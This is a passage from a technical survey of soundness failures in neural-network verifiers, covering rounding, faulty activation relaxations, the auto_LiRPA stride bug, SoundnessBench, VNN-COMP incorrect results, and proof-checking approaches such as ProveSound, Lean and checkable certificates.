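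Deliberate searches found these failures, so we can't infer from them how often ordinary proofs are wrong. A wide margin offers some protection. If the exact score for the right label exceeds every other score by at least 0.1 everywhere, rounding must shift the difference between two scores by at least 0.1 to change the label.

A verifier could account for the network's own rounding by adding the worst-case error to each layer's bounds. But that error depends on how the network runs. *TAO* (2025) points out that the order of additions, the merging of operations and the scheduling of parallel work can all vary, so the same network may give slightly different outputs on the same input. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness takes much more computation than theoretical soundness.

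### Mistakes that exact arithmetic would not prevent

The formula for an activation can be wrong, as with the misprinted constraints for hard tanh and hard sigmoid. Another example appears in the online description of wraact, the library by Ma and colleagues that computes WraAct's relaxations. For a ReLU with l = −1 and u = 2, the description gives the upper side of the triangle as x + 2y ≤ 4. This constraint excludes the real input-output pair at the corner (2, 2), where the left side is 6. The correct constraint is 3y ≤ 2x + 2.

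A correct formula still gives unsound results if the pre-activation bounds are too narrow. A bug in an earlier layer can cause this even when the activation code is correct.

The verifier may also analyze a different network from the one that runs. Someone might convert the network to another file format incorrectly, or scale the input images differently when using it. The verifier can also handle a layer incorrectly, as auto_LiRPA, the library that computes bounds for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, did with average pooling. This layer replaces each window of neighbouring values with their mean, and auto_LiRPA always treated the stride, the distance from one window to the next, as equal to the window's width. For the values 1 to 6 and a window of three, a stride of 1 gives the means 2, 3, 4 and 5, while a stride of 3 gives only 2 and 5.

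Average pooling is an affine map and needs no relaxation, so proving that the relaxation of every activation function is sound would not have revealed this bug.

### Random tests

The wraact library has more than 663 tests in 34 files. They cover ReLU, leaky ReLU and max pooling, as well as curved functions such as sigmoid and tanh. A typical soundness test builds a relaxation for a random input region, draws 10,000 random points from the region and checks that every input-output pair satisfies the constraints. Ma and colleagues report that all the tests pass.

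Such tests are good at finding large errors. The rounded chord for [−2, 4] excludes the graph on about 0.2% of the interval, so 10,000 random points would hit the faulty part about 20 times. But in 32-bit arithmetic the faulty part might be only a ten-millionth of the interval, so the same test would have about a one in a thousand chance of finding it. If the test allows a small numerical tolerance, it will miss the error.

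For a piecewise-linear function, the breakpoint test takes less computation and is more reliable. With exact arithmetic, checking three points is enough to determine whether a ReLU relaxation is sound for one pair of bounds. The result doesn't carry over to other pairs, so the test could miss a bug that appears only when, for example, l = 0.

A program can also pass its tests when the reasoning behind it is wrong. Ma and colleagues write that the convex hull of sampled points is always a valid over-approximation, which is false. If we sample ReLU on [−1, 2] in steps of 0.3, the samples include −0.1 and 0.2 but not the breakpoint at 0. The lower edge of their convex hull is at about 0.07 when x = 0, so the hull excludes the point (0, 0) on ReLU's graph.

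Their simplified listing for ReLU has a similar flaw, since it evaluates the function only at the corners of the input region. For a single neuron, this would give only the chord, and almost every random point would fail the test. The library's real code presumably adds the lower constraints separately, as WraLU does.

A verifier can also check its bounds while it runs. According to Ladner and colleagues, the tool ACT runs the network on sample inputs and compares the resulting values with its computed bounds. This can reveal pre-activation bounds that are too narrow, whatever the cause.

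### Networks with planted counterexamples

Random tests of a whole verifier can't show whether a claimed proof is correct when nobody can find a counterexample. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, solved this by training networks to give wrong answers at chosen inputs while resisting attacks everywhere else. They then ran stronger attacks and discarded every planted counterexample those attacks found, which left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. They also included properties without planted counterexamples, so that developers couldn't assume every property was false.

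They tested α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou. The table counts false proofs, with α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT set to split on activations.

| Networks | Planted counterexamples | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, without average pooling | 137 | none |
| ReLU, with average pooling | 20 | 10 each by α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT |
| Tanh | 18 | 10 by Marabou's 2023 version |
| Sigmoid | 11 | none |
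| Vision transformers | 20 | 19 by Marabou's 2023 version |

The false proofs for average pooling led to the discovery of the stride bug, which auto_LiRPA's developers fixed. Two tools that use the same library had made the same mistake, so agreement between verifiers that share code is weak evidence that a result is correct. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to an outside solver.

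The clean result for the 137 counterexamples is encouraging but limited evidence that the tools implement the ReLU triangle soundly. The tools often failed to finish, and a faulty verifier that runs out of time makes no false claim, so its fault can go undetected. On the networks with one convolutional layer, the tools proved between 7.5% and 47.5% of the properties without planted counterexamples. The benchmark also includes no leaky ReLU, hard tanh or unit step, so it doesn't test their relaxations.

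### Wrong answers at VNN-COMP

When two tools disagree at the competition, the organisers accept a claimed violation if its counterexample is valid. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the results twice, first with an exact check and then with a tolerance of one millionth. The table gives the number of incorrect results in the main track.

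| Tool | Exact check | With tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

SobolBox is a special case because it estimates the range of outputs from samples, and its developer calls its proofs unsound. The increases of 18 for CORA and 12 for NeuralSAT equal the number of proofs each tool had claimed on that year's version of SoundnessBench. α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples to all 50 properties in that benchmark.

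NNV's 19 errors come from an image benchmark with 200 properties. NNV claimed to prove 190 of them, and α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples to 29, so the two tools must have contradicted each other at least 19 times. NNV had the highest score on this benchmark with the exact check, but its score fell to zero with the tolerance. Neither score shows which tool was right, since a tolerance changes the property slightly and can make a correct proof look wrong.

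For 2026, the organisers fixed the software that evaluates counterexamples and required the input to satisfy the specification exactly. If a counterexample's output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it still earns full points, but the counterexample no longer counts against a tool that claimed a proof.

Ladner and colleagues list 955 incorrect results for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 14 for SuperSimple, 10 for ACT, 2 for SobolBox, and one each for CORA and the winner, α,β-CROWN. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples, which is consistent with Agate earning no credit for any violation. NeuralSAT and nnenum received most of their penalties (86 and 54) on a single benchmark of text classifiers.

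One benchmark, SAT ReLU, has known answers. Its designer turned 100 logic puzzles, half with a solution and half without, into ReLU networks. All 14 of SuperSimple's errors and CORA's single error occurred on this benchmark.

The competition can also miss errors. In 2026 ACT reported proving all 200 properties of a vision-transformer benchmark, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. Its results may be correct, but there are two reasons to check them. ACT came tenth overall, and a similar 2023 result, in which Marabou reported proving every property of a vision-transformer benchmark, later turned out to be unsound, according to Zhou and colleagues.

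### Proofs that cover all bounds

A proof can cover all numbers, while a test checks only particular ones. For example, the earlier convexity argument showed that the ReLU chord is sound for every l < 0 < u.

*ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) introduced a language in which developers can write a verifier's rules in a few dozen lines, so that a program can check automatically whether the rules are sound. The first version of the check handled any network architecture up to a fixed size. Its successor, ProveSound, the tool mentioned earlier that passes soundness conditions to an automatic solver, allows any number of layers. It checks a small symbolic network that contains only the neurons a rule refers to, with variables in place of all the numbers. If the rule is sound for every value of these variables, it is sound for every network.

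The main example in the ProveSound paper is DeepPoly, including its rules for affine layers and ReLU. The paper reports that ProveSound can prove rules correct or detect bugs in them, for both existing and new verifiers. The method could also catch a misprint like the one for hard tanh, because the solver would look for values of l, u and x that violate the constraint.

Their printed ReLU rule uses the chord unless l > 0 or u < 0, so it divides by zero when l and u are both 0. A program needs a separate case that sets y = 0.

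ProveSound checks the rules but not the code that implements them. Singh and colleagues explain that libraries such as auto_LiRPA are too large and complicated for this kind of analysis, so ProveSound checks a separate description of the mathematics. A correct description of average pooling would pass even if the library handled the stride wrongly. Users also have to trust the solver, and the proof applies to real numbers, whereas the software rounds.

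A proof assistant such as Lean reduces how much software users have to trust, because a small core program checks every step of the proof. TorchLean, the Lean formalisation by George and colleagues, defines both the network and what counts as a sound step in the same system, which leaves less room for a mismatch between them. Someone still has to make sure that the network defined in Lean matches the one in use.

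### Proofs for individual answers

A verifier can instead provide evidence for each answer, which a simpler program then checks. Take the earlier claim that ReLU(x) − x never exceeds 1 for x between −1 and 1. The triangle gives y − x/2 ≤ 1/2, and the lower bound on x gives −x ≤ 1. Adding half of the second inequality to the first gives

y − x ≤ 1.

The evidence is the two multipliers, 1 and 1/2. A verifier may need a large linear-programming solver to find them, but the checker only has to add fractions. It can do this exactly, so rounding errors and bugs in the solver can't make it accept a false conclusion from correct constraints. If the verifier splits the problem, it supplies multipliers for every part, and the checker also confirms that the parts cover all the inputs.

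Marabou's developers published a method for producing such proofs in 2022. Zhou and colleagues point out that it works with only one underlying verifier, so it can't be used to test most other tools. The competition's organisers hope to require checkable proofs from all tools eventually.

The checker still needs a correct rule for each activation function. If it accepted the faulty constraint x + 2y ≤ 4 for ReLU, it would also accept false conclusions drawn from it. The checker's code must also be correct, and it must read the network and property the user wants to verify. A proof using exact fractions applies to the network evaluated in exact arithmetic, so rounding in the deployed network needs a separate argument.
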